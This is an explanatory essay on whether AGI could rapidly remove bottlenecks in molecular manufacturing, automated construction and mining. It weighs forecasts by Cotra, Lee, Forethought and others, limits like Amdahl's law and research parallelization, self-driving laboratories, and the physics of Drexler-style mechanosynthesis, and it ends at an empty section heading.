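# Could AGI quickly solve the bottlenecks in nanotechnology, construction and mining?

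## What does it mean for AGI to solve physical bottlenecks quickly?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as humans can. Most forecasts about AGI concern software and research, but some also cover physical industry. In those forecasts, machines would mine ore, build factories and perhaps assemble materials molecule by molecule within a few years of AGI, and industry would grow far faster than it ever has. Whether that is likely depends on what slows this work today and how much of the delay comes from a lack of good thinking.

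Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies far faster than people can, and would also develop its own more capable successors. She thinks that after a year or two of this they would likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar timescale. It assumes that humanity would develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes within another 500 years of ordinary progress, so superhuman AI working a hundred times faster could do it in about five. This estimate holds only if every part of the work speeds up a hundredfold, including the time spent waiting.

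*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), published in Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, quotes Cotra and challenges claims of this kind. The essay gives Denain and Ho's own views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole. They split the claim in two. The first half is that AI gets much better very fast once it automates AI research. They find this quite plausible, and the months since have not made it less so. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The second half is that enough of these very capable AIs could build the futuristic technologies in a couple of years, which amounts to saying that the main thing missing today is capable workers. Denain and Ho complain that almost nobody has checked this half, because almost nobody has worked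 out how hard any particular technology is to develop.

Their remedy has three steps. Someone defines a specific technology concretely, then fixes assumptions about the AI (how many copies, how fast they run, what machines they control), then estimates the time or resources the job would take. They could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Forecasts of economic growth are a poor substitute because a world economy a hundred times larger might still lack molecular nanotechnology.

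Denain and Ho respond to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence with a lower bound on its abilities. They suppose a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these AIs could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Showing that expert-level AIs would fail wouldn't rule out success by smarter ones, but it would identify the extra ability the forecast depends on. The essay gives no difficulty estimate of its own for nanotechnology, so it leaves Cotra's claim unsupported but doesn't refute it.

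### What the terms cover

AGI does not by itself include robot bodies. An AI could count as AGI if it could run a mining company's entire engineering office, from the geological model to the payroll, but could not replace a worn conveyor belt. Other definitions differ on this point. OpenAI's, which Cotra quotes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and much valuable work is manual. Everyday use of the term has become looser still. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel on which seven or eight people out of ten thought that AI able to do everything humans can do would more likely than not exist by 2030. About eight out of ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them, some fell back on a weaker definition of AGI.

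AI in late 2026 is very strong in some kinds of thinking and weak in others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. The same month, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, found with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified, but three days later Zvi's *AI #196* treated it as settled. Physical ability lags well behind. Companies build humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra herself, debating the journalist Timothy B. Lee, called them "not very useful right now".

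Molecular manufacturing means making large products with nanoscale machines that guide reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. For example, a cabinet-sized factory could take in a simple gas and use tiny mechanical arms to place every carbon atom in a solid rod of diamond-like material. The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out a design of this kind on paper in the early 1990s. Proteins instead self-assemble, drifting about until they meet a partner they fit, and AI is already useful for designing them. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it tested 322 proteins from design work by GPT-6.2 and that 35 of them, about one in nine, bound their targets. But a protein that binds its target is still far from a machine that builds things, and finding those 35 required making and testing all 322.

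The looser word "nanotechnology" blurs this difference. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Cotra described it as the ability to precisely manufacture very small things that copy themselves very quickly and do all sorts of jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her debate with Lee, she imagined AI directing wet-laboratory research towards small, self-replicating, "semi-biological" machines. An engineered microbe could fit both descriptions without any mechanical arm placing molecules. Bacteria already copy themselves quickly, so a forecast of "nanotechnology" may refer to something much closer to existing biology than the diamond rod, and it helps to know which one a forecaster means before arguing about the date.

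Automated construction means machines doing all the work on a building site. For example, they would build a data centre on a bare field, from the earthworks to the last cable, with nobody on site. In an automated copper mine in Chile, machines would drill, blast, haul and crush the ore, and other machines would repair the drills and trucks. Lee points out that if robots do 99% of the work at such a mine, somebody still has to be there to do the last 1%.

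A later post in Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring automation by how much output would fall if the humans were removed. In every major sector today, Cotra writes, it would fall by 100%. In her terms, a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A mine with driverless trucks and human mechanics has not reached adequacy. It may still produce far more per worker than a mine without such trucks, just as farms produced more per worker with tractors, so a sector can gain a great deal from automation while still depending entirely on people.

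### Solved in what sense, and how soon?

People who say AGI would "solve" one of these technologies may mean that it would find a design, get a first system working, or put the technology to use across the economy. The table roughly describes what each would look like.

| | A known design | A first working system | Deployment at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | A complete plan, down to the reactions that place each molecule, with good reason to trust it | One machine makes a product large enough to hold | Such machines make a noticeable share of the world's goods |
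| Automated construction | Plans for machines and software that cover every task on a site | One site without workers finishes one ordinary building | Sites without workers put up most new factories and power plants |
| Automated mining | Plans that cover every task in a mine, repairs included | One mine runs for a year with nobody there | Mines without workers supply most of the world's metal |

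The gaps between the columns can be long. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket entered outer space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communication satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI cites both cases as evidence that people can sometimes see a workable design long before anyone builds it, and acknowledges choosing them to make this point. The cases are weak evidence of how long the gap must be, because rockets had few researchers and little funding for much of that time, and abundant AI labour would change that.

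Getting from the second column to the third takes a different kind of work. Six years before his debate with Cotra, Lee wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots were delivering lunches at George Mason University. The robots worked, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are not everywhere, although he can't name a major hardware breakthrough that they lacked. His best guess is that some mixture of reliability, repair, the human labour of looking after the robots, and thin margins held them back. He expects something similar with humanoid robots, with 10 to 20 years between a prototype that has all the abilities of a human body and a hundred million or more cheap, repairable units. This is one journalist's judgement from a few cases, and none of the companies involved had AGI to help.

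After AGI arrives, it might take months, a few years or decades to remove a bottleneck. Cotra's year or two and the forum essay's five years both fall in the middle span, so a bottleneck counts as solved quickly if AGI removes it within about five years. Some people expect faster change. In the view presented in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Cotra places at the far end of the range, an AI that had suddenly become vastly smarter than people could have extreme effects on the physical world almost at once.

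Forecasts of how quickly AGI could solve physical bottlenecks count from different starting points. Cotra's year or two begins when a vast population of superhuman agents is already at work, which could be some time after the first AGI. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* dismisses massive change in the next few years and speaks of decades, but those decades are mostly the wait for AI to become more adaptable than people, and it predicts that the transformation will follow "fairly soon thereafter". Cotra and Lee disagree about more than the starting point. Both forecast when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems have enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to go on multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a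 median of fifty, but he would not be surprised if the cognitive abilities were ready within ten, so most of his fifty years is for the physical part.

### Why mines and building sites come into it

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough research note, sketches how physical growth might go after AI has automated thinking. First, AI directs human workers, watching through their phones' cameras and microphones and advising each of them as they work. This needs no new machines, but the gains stop once people are working about as well as they can. Then robots and other machines replace human labour and build more robot factories. Forethought calls this loop an industrial explosion and tentatively estimates that its early doublings would take around a year each. Nanotechnology comes last and could make growth faster still, because smaller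 machines can copy themselves faster.

We can only guess whether advanced nanotechnology would come before or after an industrial explosion. Forethought allows that AI might develop it first, and Cotra thinks small biological machines might come before the robot economy. If either is right, mines and building sites matter less to the speed of growth. But Forethought also points out that some research may not accelerate until there is much more physical equipment for experiments. If that applies to nanotechnology, it would have to wait for ordinary industry.

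Ordinary industry needs mined materials and new buildings, so it cannot grow rapidly for long unless mining and construction keep up. According to Forethought, an individual robot will probably never copy itself. Instead, a whole set of factories would copy itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Cotra describes one such chain for AI, in which robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct giant buildings to house the chips and then build the power supply. If the stock of robots and factories doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many after five years. Even with perfect recycling of the original stock, 31 of every 32 machines would need newly extracted material, unless designers found ways to use much less of it, and most would also need new buildings to house them.

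### Four kinds of obstacle

What stands in the way of these technologies falls into four kinds, and more intelligence helps with them to very different degrees.

AGI is most likely to solve a bottleneck quickly when the bottleneck is missing knowledge, so that nobody could do the job even with unlimited equipment. Some of this knowledge does not exist yet, and some exists only in the memories and habits of particular workers. Lee thinks it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on that unwritten knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second point is sound, but trial and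 error on real machines takes time.

That is the second kind, slow experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though unevenly. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, would gain most. Particle physics and drug development would gain less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. Robotics has slow experiments too. A cleverer engineer could look for a faster test that predicts whether the motor in a robot's elbow will survive ten years of wear, but couldn't find the answer by reasoning alone.

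A shortage of machines and materials can also limit progress, even when everyone knows exactly what to build. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies immediately, but Forethought notes that it will take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after someone has developed a perfect one. Better thinking can improve factories, find substitutes for scarce metals and cut waste, but existing factories still have to make the equipment for the first improved one.

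The last kind is human permission, such as planning consent, safety approval, a landowner's signature or a board's decision to spend the money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to institutions with rigid schedules, which would not speed up along with the technology. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, raises a broader version of this worry. The speaker denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work, and studies the factors beyond capability that decide whether people use AI. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. That is less obviously true of a copper mine that could pollute a river.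 Second Thoughts describes a scenario for 2055 in which ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres and double their numbers every year, without permits or environmental reviews because nobody lives there.

Real delays often mix these kinds, and what AGI could do about them depends on the mix. If a laboratory is slow because forty teams share one microscope, buying more microscopes fixes the delay. But extra microscopes will mostly sit unused if each experiment depends on the previous result.

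## How much can AI speed up research that needs experiments?

Some experiments take the same time however intelligent the researcher is. Researchers have to wait for cells to divide and for ceramics to finish reacting in the furnace. Faster thinking shortens the rest of a project, but the project still takes at least as long as these experiments do.

### The limit that waiting sets

Suppose a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of waiting that AI can't shorten. If AI thinks 100 times faster than people do, the thinking takes about 26 days and the whole project about 3.1 years. The project can't take less than three years, however fast the AI thinks.

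More generally, if a share s of the time is spent waiting and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. As k grows, (1 − s)/k approaches zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to scientific progress in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. In his example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, and the whole job goes only about 1.65 times faster.

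| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When a claimed speedup is large, even a small share of waiting that AI can't shorten reduces it greatly. If such waiting made up 10% of the forum essay's 500 years of ordinary progress, the essay's superhuman AI would need about 55 years instead of five.

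It is easy to underestimate s, because it has to include every hour for which the experiment would hold up the project if thinking were instant, even hours that people now fill with useful work. A chemist whose sample is in the furnace overnight may spend the evening planning the next one, so a diary of her week would show hardly any idle time. Even if AI did the planning in a second, she would still have to wait overnight for the sample.

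### Cutting the waiting

The formula treats s as fixed, but s may change over a few years. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested thinking about this in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what timescale. He borrowed the idea from economics. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

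Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. They would still be limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the need for human consent, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to be severe at first. Over time, he thinks, AI would find ways around most of them, but not the laws of physics.

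Suppose the three years of waiting in the ten-year project consist of 36 month-long experiments, each of which depends on the one before.

AI could choose better experiments. If it learnt as much from 18 experiments as people learn from 36, the floor would fall to 18 months. There is some evidence that machines can choose well. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated experiments, describes Eve, a robot that screens chemical libraries for possible drugs. Economic modelling by Eve's developers found that using AI to pick compounds did better than standard screening. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments within AI research. It estimates that the systems' skill doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. An earlier forecast had assumed about 8 points.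 But AI experiments run on computers, and nobody knows whether skill at choosing experiments that need furnaces and microscopes improves as fast. Choosing well also can't make up for an instrument that records too little. Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's without new accelerator data, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

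Running experiments in parallel can save even more time, but with sharply diminishing returns. Suppose each experiment gives a yes or a no, and the answer decides what to try next. Ten rounds of this involve 1,023 possible experiments. A laboratory with 1,023 sets of equipment could run them all in one month and work out afterwards which path was right, so a 36-month project would take four months. Covering twenty rounds at once would take about a million sets of equipment and only halve the time again, to two months. This approach doesn't work if an experiment needs the physical product of the previous one, such as a crystal that has to be grown before it can be measured.

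Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one, but notes that its predictions leave out properties that matter for drugs and that experiments reveal. Predictions replace even less of the experimental work in materials science. According to *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, AI has identified millions of structures that should be stable, but chemists had made only several hundred of them when the review was published. Chemists can't work out which powders to mix or how long to heat them just from a calculation that a crystal would be stable. Simulation works best where people already have enough measurements to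 check it against, and a radically new technology starts with few of them.

Faster instruments shorten each experiment. If each took a week instead of a month, the 36 experiments would take a little over eight months. Amodei suggests that AI might invent ways to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals, which would save months at a time. But someone has to design and build the new instrument first, and even then the speed of the process being studied limits how fast the experiment can go. Many laboratory protocols involve growing bacteria or waiting for a reaction, and Amodei sees no obvious way to speed those up.

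He is nevertheless optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of that delay seems to have come from lacking the idea, which AI could supply. He also thinks that most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. This may not be true of machinery, where engineers often need one tool to build the next.

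### Dividing research among more workers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, explains why a company that copied an AI researcher a million times wouldn't get results a million times sooner. Twice the workers, land and machines can make at least twice as many chairs by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the problem into different useful tasks, do them simultaneously and combine the results.

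In economists' usual growth models, doubling the number of researchers may less than double the speed of progress. But every further doubling speeds progress up by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and gives the example of a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes. Someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and it will probably take several rounds of this before the factory gets much better. The team could run many of those tests at once with an accurate simulator of the production line, but they would need to have the simulator first.

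His model therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. The amount of useful research is limited by the supply of researchers or by how much research these tools can support at once, whichever is smaller. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the limit. Automated research could make the tools the limit instead, because the number of AI researchers could grow extremely quickly.

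The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of explosive progress still hold. If it lags behind them but still improves faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

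Trammell doesn't say which of these is likely, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones have learned, and he expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies also share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes measuring the effect by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

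His argument is mainly about AI research, where experiments are computations and faster chips can shorten them. Materials laboratories have the same problem, but their experiments are slower. Without an estimate of how quickly parallelization technology improves, the argument is a reason to distrust precise dates, but it can't show that any particular technology will take decades.

### A century in a decade?

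In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, but they think the number of AI researchers will grow so fast that this hardly matters. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers working remotely who would contribute as much. On their figures from March 2025, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers was growing by about 4% a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched the human total, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade.

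To turn effort into progress, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, so a hundred times more researchers advance technology about 32 times faster. They set β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these numbers, research effort must grow roughly 600-fold by the end of the decade to fit a century of progress into ten years. If it grew ten-million-fold, those ten years would bring more than 300 years of progress.

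This version leaves out laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse add them by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade would then need up to ten times more thinking than before. But their formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit. A chemistry department that lost half its furnaces could keep up its pace with about 35% more thinking, and one that lost 99 out of 100 could do it with about seven times as much. More thinking could plausibly make up for losing half the furnaces, but not 99 out of 100, and a ten-million-fold increase in thinking with the same laboratories relies on far more extreme substitution.

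A footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, crediting Trammell, assumes more pessimistically that every tenfold increase in research effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate, much as each extra round of yes-or-no experiments needs twice the equipment. A ten-million-fold increase then raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than they suggest, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, or roughly 70 years of progress in ten. Their aggressive scenario, with a hundred-trillion-fold increase, would give about 130 years. Both figures would fall if ideas also got harder to find.

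MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI could make up for slow experiments by doing the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most informative ones, and that investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment. They add that their claim is about average progress, so it could hold even if medicine or particle physics did not advance at all. That is a fair defence, but it means that they could be right about the average while mining machinery or nanotechnology advanced much more slowly.

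In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, models Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence. He treats research as a collection of tasks, some for people and some for machines, where weak performance at one task holds back the whole to a degree set by a parameter, θ. In his main example θ is −1, which means that the times for different tasks add up, as they do in the ten-year project. He assumes that machines of all kinds initially account for a third of research spending.

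| What becomes infinitely productive | Spending on everything else, before the change | Most that research can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |
| Half of the machine tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 times |

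Jones works out the first four rows. The last one applies his formula to something closer to AGI with capable robots, which could do everything human researchers do but would still need microscopes, buildings and materials. Those account for a sixth of spending in this example, so the 1/s limit would suggest a speed-up of six. The other factor of six comes from spending the researchers' pay on equipment instead. The laboratory can then buy six times as much of it, and Jones assumes that the equipment-heavy tasks go six times faster as a result. A laboratory could get that second gain by testing many samples at once, but buying more furnaces wouldn't shorten a single reaction that takes a month. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design and perhaps modest ones in drug development.

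Economists disagree about how long such limits would last, because AI and robots could keep taking over more of the remaining tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that feed into each other, with higher output funding more research. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. In physical research, the speed of automation depends largely on how well machines can run a laboratory.

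### What self-driving laboratories have done

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. This reduces delays because the robots can work all night and the software can plan the next test as soon as it has a result. Existing systems have grown carbon nanotubes at chosen rates and tuned tiny light-emitting crystals. Without direct human intervention, an X-ray facility mapped the structures that a type of polymer forms.

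The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is the best-known example, partly because of a dispute over what it made. It tried to make inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders and heated them. Machine-learning models then identified each product from how it scattered X-rays. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made around forty new materials.

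Just over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They put the claim at 43 novel materials and concluded that two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds. The predicted crystals were ordered, with each metal in its own place in the repeating pattern, whereas in the known versions different metals share the same places more or less at random. The two can give very similar X-ray patterns, and Leeman and colleagues criticised how the A-Lab's software had interpreted them.

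In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team acknowledged the concerns about both the identification of the structures and the claims of novelty. They changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials". Xu and colleagues give the corrected result as 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, with four more cases inconclusive. That is still about two compounds a day, which is impressive for a laboratory run by robots, but it doesn't settle how many of the 36 were new.

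The furnaces ran for 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the original paper. Much of that delay was probably due to the usual slowness of journals, which AI could reduce. But someone still had to work out how the atoms were arranged, and making samples faster didn't speed that up. A laboratory that automates synthesis without speeding up identification will mostly accumulate samples that nobody has properly identified.

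For this reason, Xu and colleagues object to describing a self-driving laboratory by a single acceleration factor. They would count attempted experiments, valid measurements and independently confirmed findings separately. They give the example of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, whose self-driving software increased its average daily distance about tenfold. The rover reached more rocks, but driving farther did not by itself show what they were made of. Xu and colleagues also want evaluations to include the work people do, since even a highly automated laboratory may still rely on a person to choose the goal, rescue a failed run or confirm the result.

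## What would molecular manufacturing require, and does physics allow it?

The number of experiments needed to develop molecular manufacturing depends on what its machines would have to do. Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981) proposed that once chemists could design proteins, they could use them to build machinery that brings reactive molecules together with atomic precision. He worked out what more advanced machinery might look like in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in a book, *Nanosystems* (1992). The book starts from the physics of vibration, friction and chemical reactions and ends with a design for a whole factory. All of this work is calculation, and although Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports a new way to place carbon atoms in the laboratory, it still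 calls Drexler's full vision far from reality.

The central process is mechanosynthesis, forming or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. A chemist normally mixes trillions of molecules and lets them collide at random, which works well when one site on a molecule is much more reactive than the others. But a flat diamond surface has a vast number of nearly identical sites, and a dissolved molecule is about as likely to react at one as at its neighbour. A machine could choose the site by holding the molecule against it.

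### From feedstock to finished product

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarises Drexler's design for a factory that would weigh about a kilogram, take in a solution of small organic molecules and make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour.

The factory would first sort its feedstock. A wheel set into the factory's wall would have pockets around its rim, shaped to fit only one kind of molecule. A pocket facing outwards would bind a molecule from the solution, the turning wheel would carry it through the wall, and a rod would push it out on the other side. Some wrong molecules would get through, so several wheels would work in series. If each wheel let through one in a thousand of the wrong molecules that reached it, five in a row would let through one in 10^15.

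The sorted molecules would all face the same way, and other machinery would attach them to tools as reactive fragments. Drexler compares such a tool to a single-shot stapler, because it arrives loaded with a few atoms and needs replacing once it has attached them. For example, a mechanical arm could move a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms over one spot on a growing piece of diamond, press until the pair bonds to the surface, and pull back. If the surface holds the pair more strongly than the tool does, the pair would stay behind. The arm would then swap the empty tool for a loaded one and move to the next spot.

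In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an article in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler explains that a molecular manufacturing machine would only guide reactive molecules, by limiting how they can move, and that the molecules would bond through ordinary chemistry. He objects to the common description of the process as picking up atoms one at a time.

A programmable arm is flexible but inefficient for making parts that the factory needs by the billion. Drexler would therefore use mills for most of the early work. A mill resembles a conveyor belt with stations along it, each performing the same reaction on every workpiece that passes. The mills would make blocks up to about a micrometre wide. A diamond cube of that size contains about 180 billion atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would take about two days to build one.

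Arms would then join the blocks into larger ones. Drexler's full design has ten stages, with bigger and slower machines at each. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also covers a simpler arrangement in which each stage joins eight blocks into one that is twice as wide, so going from a nanometre to a metre takes about 30 stages. This needn't be slow, because if each stage takes twice as long as the one before, as its machines are twice the size, all 30 together take less than twice as long as the last.

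### How accurately could a warm machine place a molecule?

At room temperature, the arm and the workpiece both vibrate. The typical sideways error at the arm's tip is

σ = √(kT / k_s)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and k_s is the arm's stiffness, the force needed per unit of sideways displacement at the tip. The formula follows from treating the arm as a spring. A spring displaced by x stores ½k_s x² of energy, and heat supplies an average of ½kT of this energy in each direction of motion, so the average of x² is kT / k_s.

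At 300 K, the thermal energy kT is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the typical error in the tip's position is about 0.02 nanometres. A carbon-carbon bond in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the tip usually stays well within one bond length of its target. Large errors become rare very quickly as the arm gets stiffer.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical error (nanometres) | Chance of being over 0.15 nanometres off along one axis at a given moment |
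|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.029 | 2 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 in 10 trillion |

An arm would vibrate a thousand times or more during an operation lasting a millionth of a second, so it is more likely to stray at some point than the table shows. A designer would therefore want extra stiffness. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the stiffness of everything connecting the tip to the workpiece also matters. If the arm and the clamp holding the workpiece each have a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, their combined stiffness is only 5, which makes a large error about a million times more likely.

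This is why Drexler's designs use short, thick arms made from something like diamond, which is at least a hundred times stiffer than protein. Shrinking makes the problem worse, because an arm that is half as long and half as thick is half as stiff. Cooling an arm from room temperature to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, improves its accuracy as much as making it nearly four times stiffer.

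A reliable reaction takes more than accurate positioning. The molecules have to react before the arm moves on, so either the energy barrier between them must be low or the arm must push them over it. The result must also be much more stable than the alternatives. The odds of finding the atoms in a state that is higher in energy by ΔE are roughly exp(−ΔE / kT), so getting failures down to one in a trillion takes a difference of about 28 kT, or 0.7 electronvolts. When the arm pulls back, the atoms can stay on the surface or leave with the tool, so the relevant difference is between the energies of those two sets of bonds. That difference varies from reaction to reaction and could be far smaller than the 3.6 electronvolts or so it takes to break a carbon-carbon bond.

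The system would also have to prevent unwanted reactions. Atoms on a bare diamond surface have unused bonds, so they may bond to each other or to the wrong part of the tool. A stray water or oxygen molecule could ruin the tool's tip. The workspace would therefore need to be a near-perfect vacuum, or contain nothing that reacts with the tools, even though the feedstock arrives in a liquid.

### Why could small machines work so fast?

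At a metre per second, an arm a metre long takes a second to travel its own length, while an arm 100 nanometres long takes a ten-millionth of a second. At a given speed, the number of cycles per second is inversely proportional to length. Smaller machines can keep the same speed because starting and stopping strains them no more than it strains large ones. They accelerate harder, but each unit of their cross-sectional area has less mass to move.

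*Nanosystems* gives a rate of more than a million operations per second for each device. A 100-nanometre arm could reach that rate by moving at only about a tenth of a metre per second. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts the arm in Drexler's design at about 4 million atoms. At a million operations per second, with one or two atoms placed per operation, the arm would process its own mass in two to four seconds. A one-kilogram device that placed a million atoms per second would take about 1.6 trillion years to process its own mass.

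Even a fast arm could build almost nothing by itself, which is why Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, designs a factory of many small fabricators. If arms did all the placing, making a kilogram of diamond in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion of them. Each arm processes its own mass every four seconds, so together they would weigh only about a gram. Nearly all of the factory's one-kilogram mass would be other equipment, including the systems for sorting, joining, power, control and cooling, so the factory would need about an hour to make its own mass, although an arm needs only seconds.

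Rintamaki, who is broadly sympathetic to Drexler, suspects the arm would place atoms no faster than a scanning probe microscope, an instrument whose sharp tip images a surface and can move single atoms or molecules on it. Mark Friedenbach, whose comments Rintamaki prints, replies that these microscopes are slow because large components drive the tip, and a nanoscale arm wouldn't have that limitation. The scaling argument supports Friedenbach on how fast the arm can move, but it doesn't establish that a given reaction will finish within a millionth of a second.

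### Errors and heat

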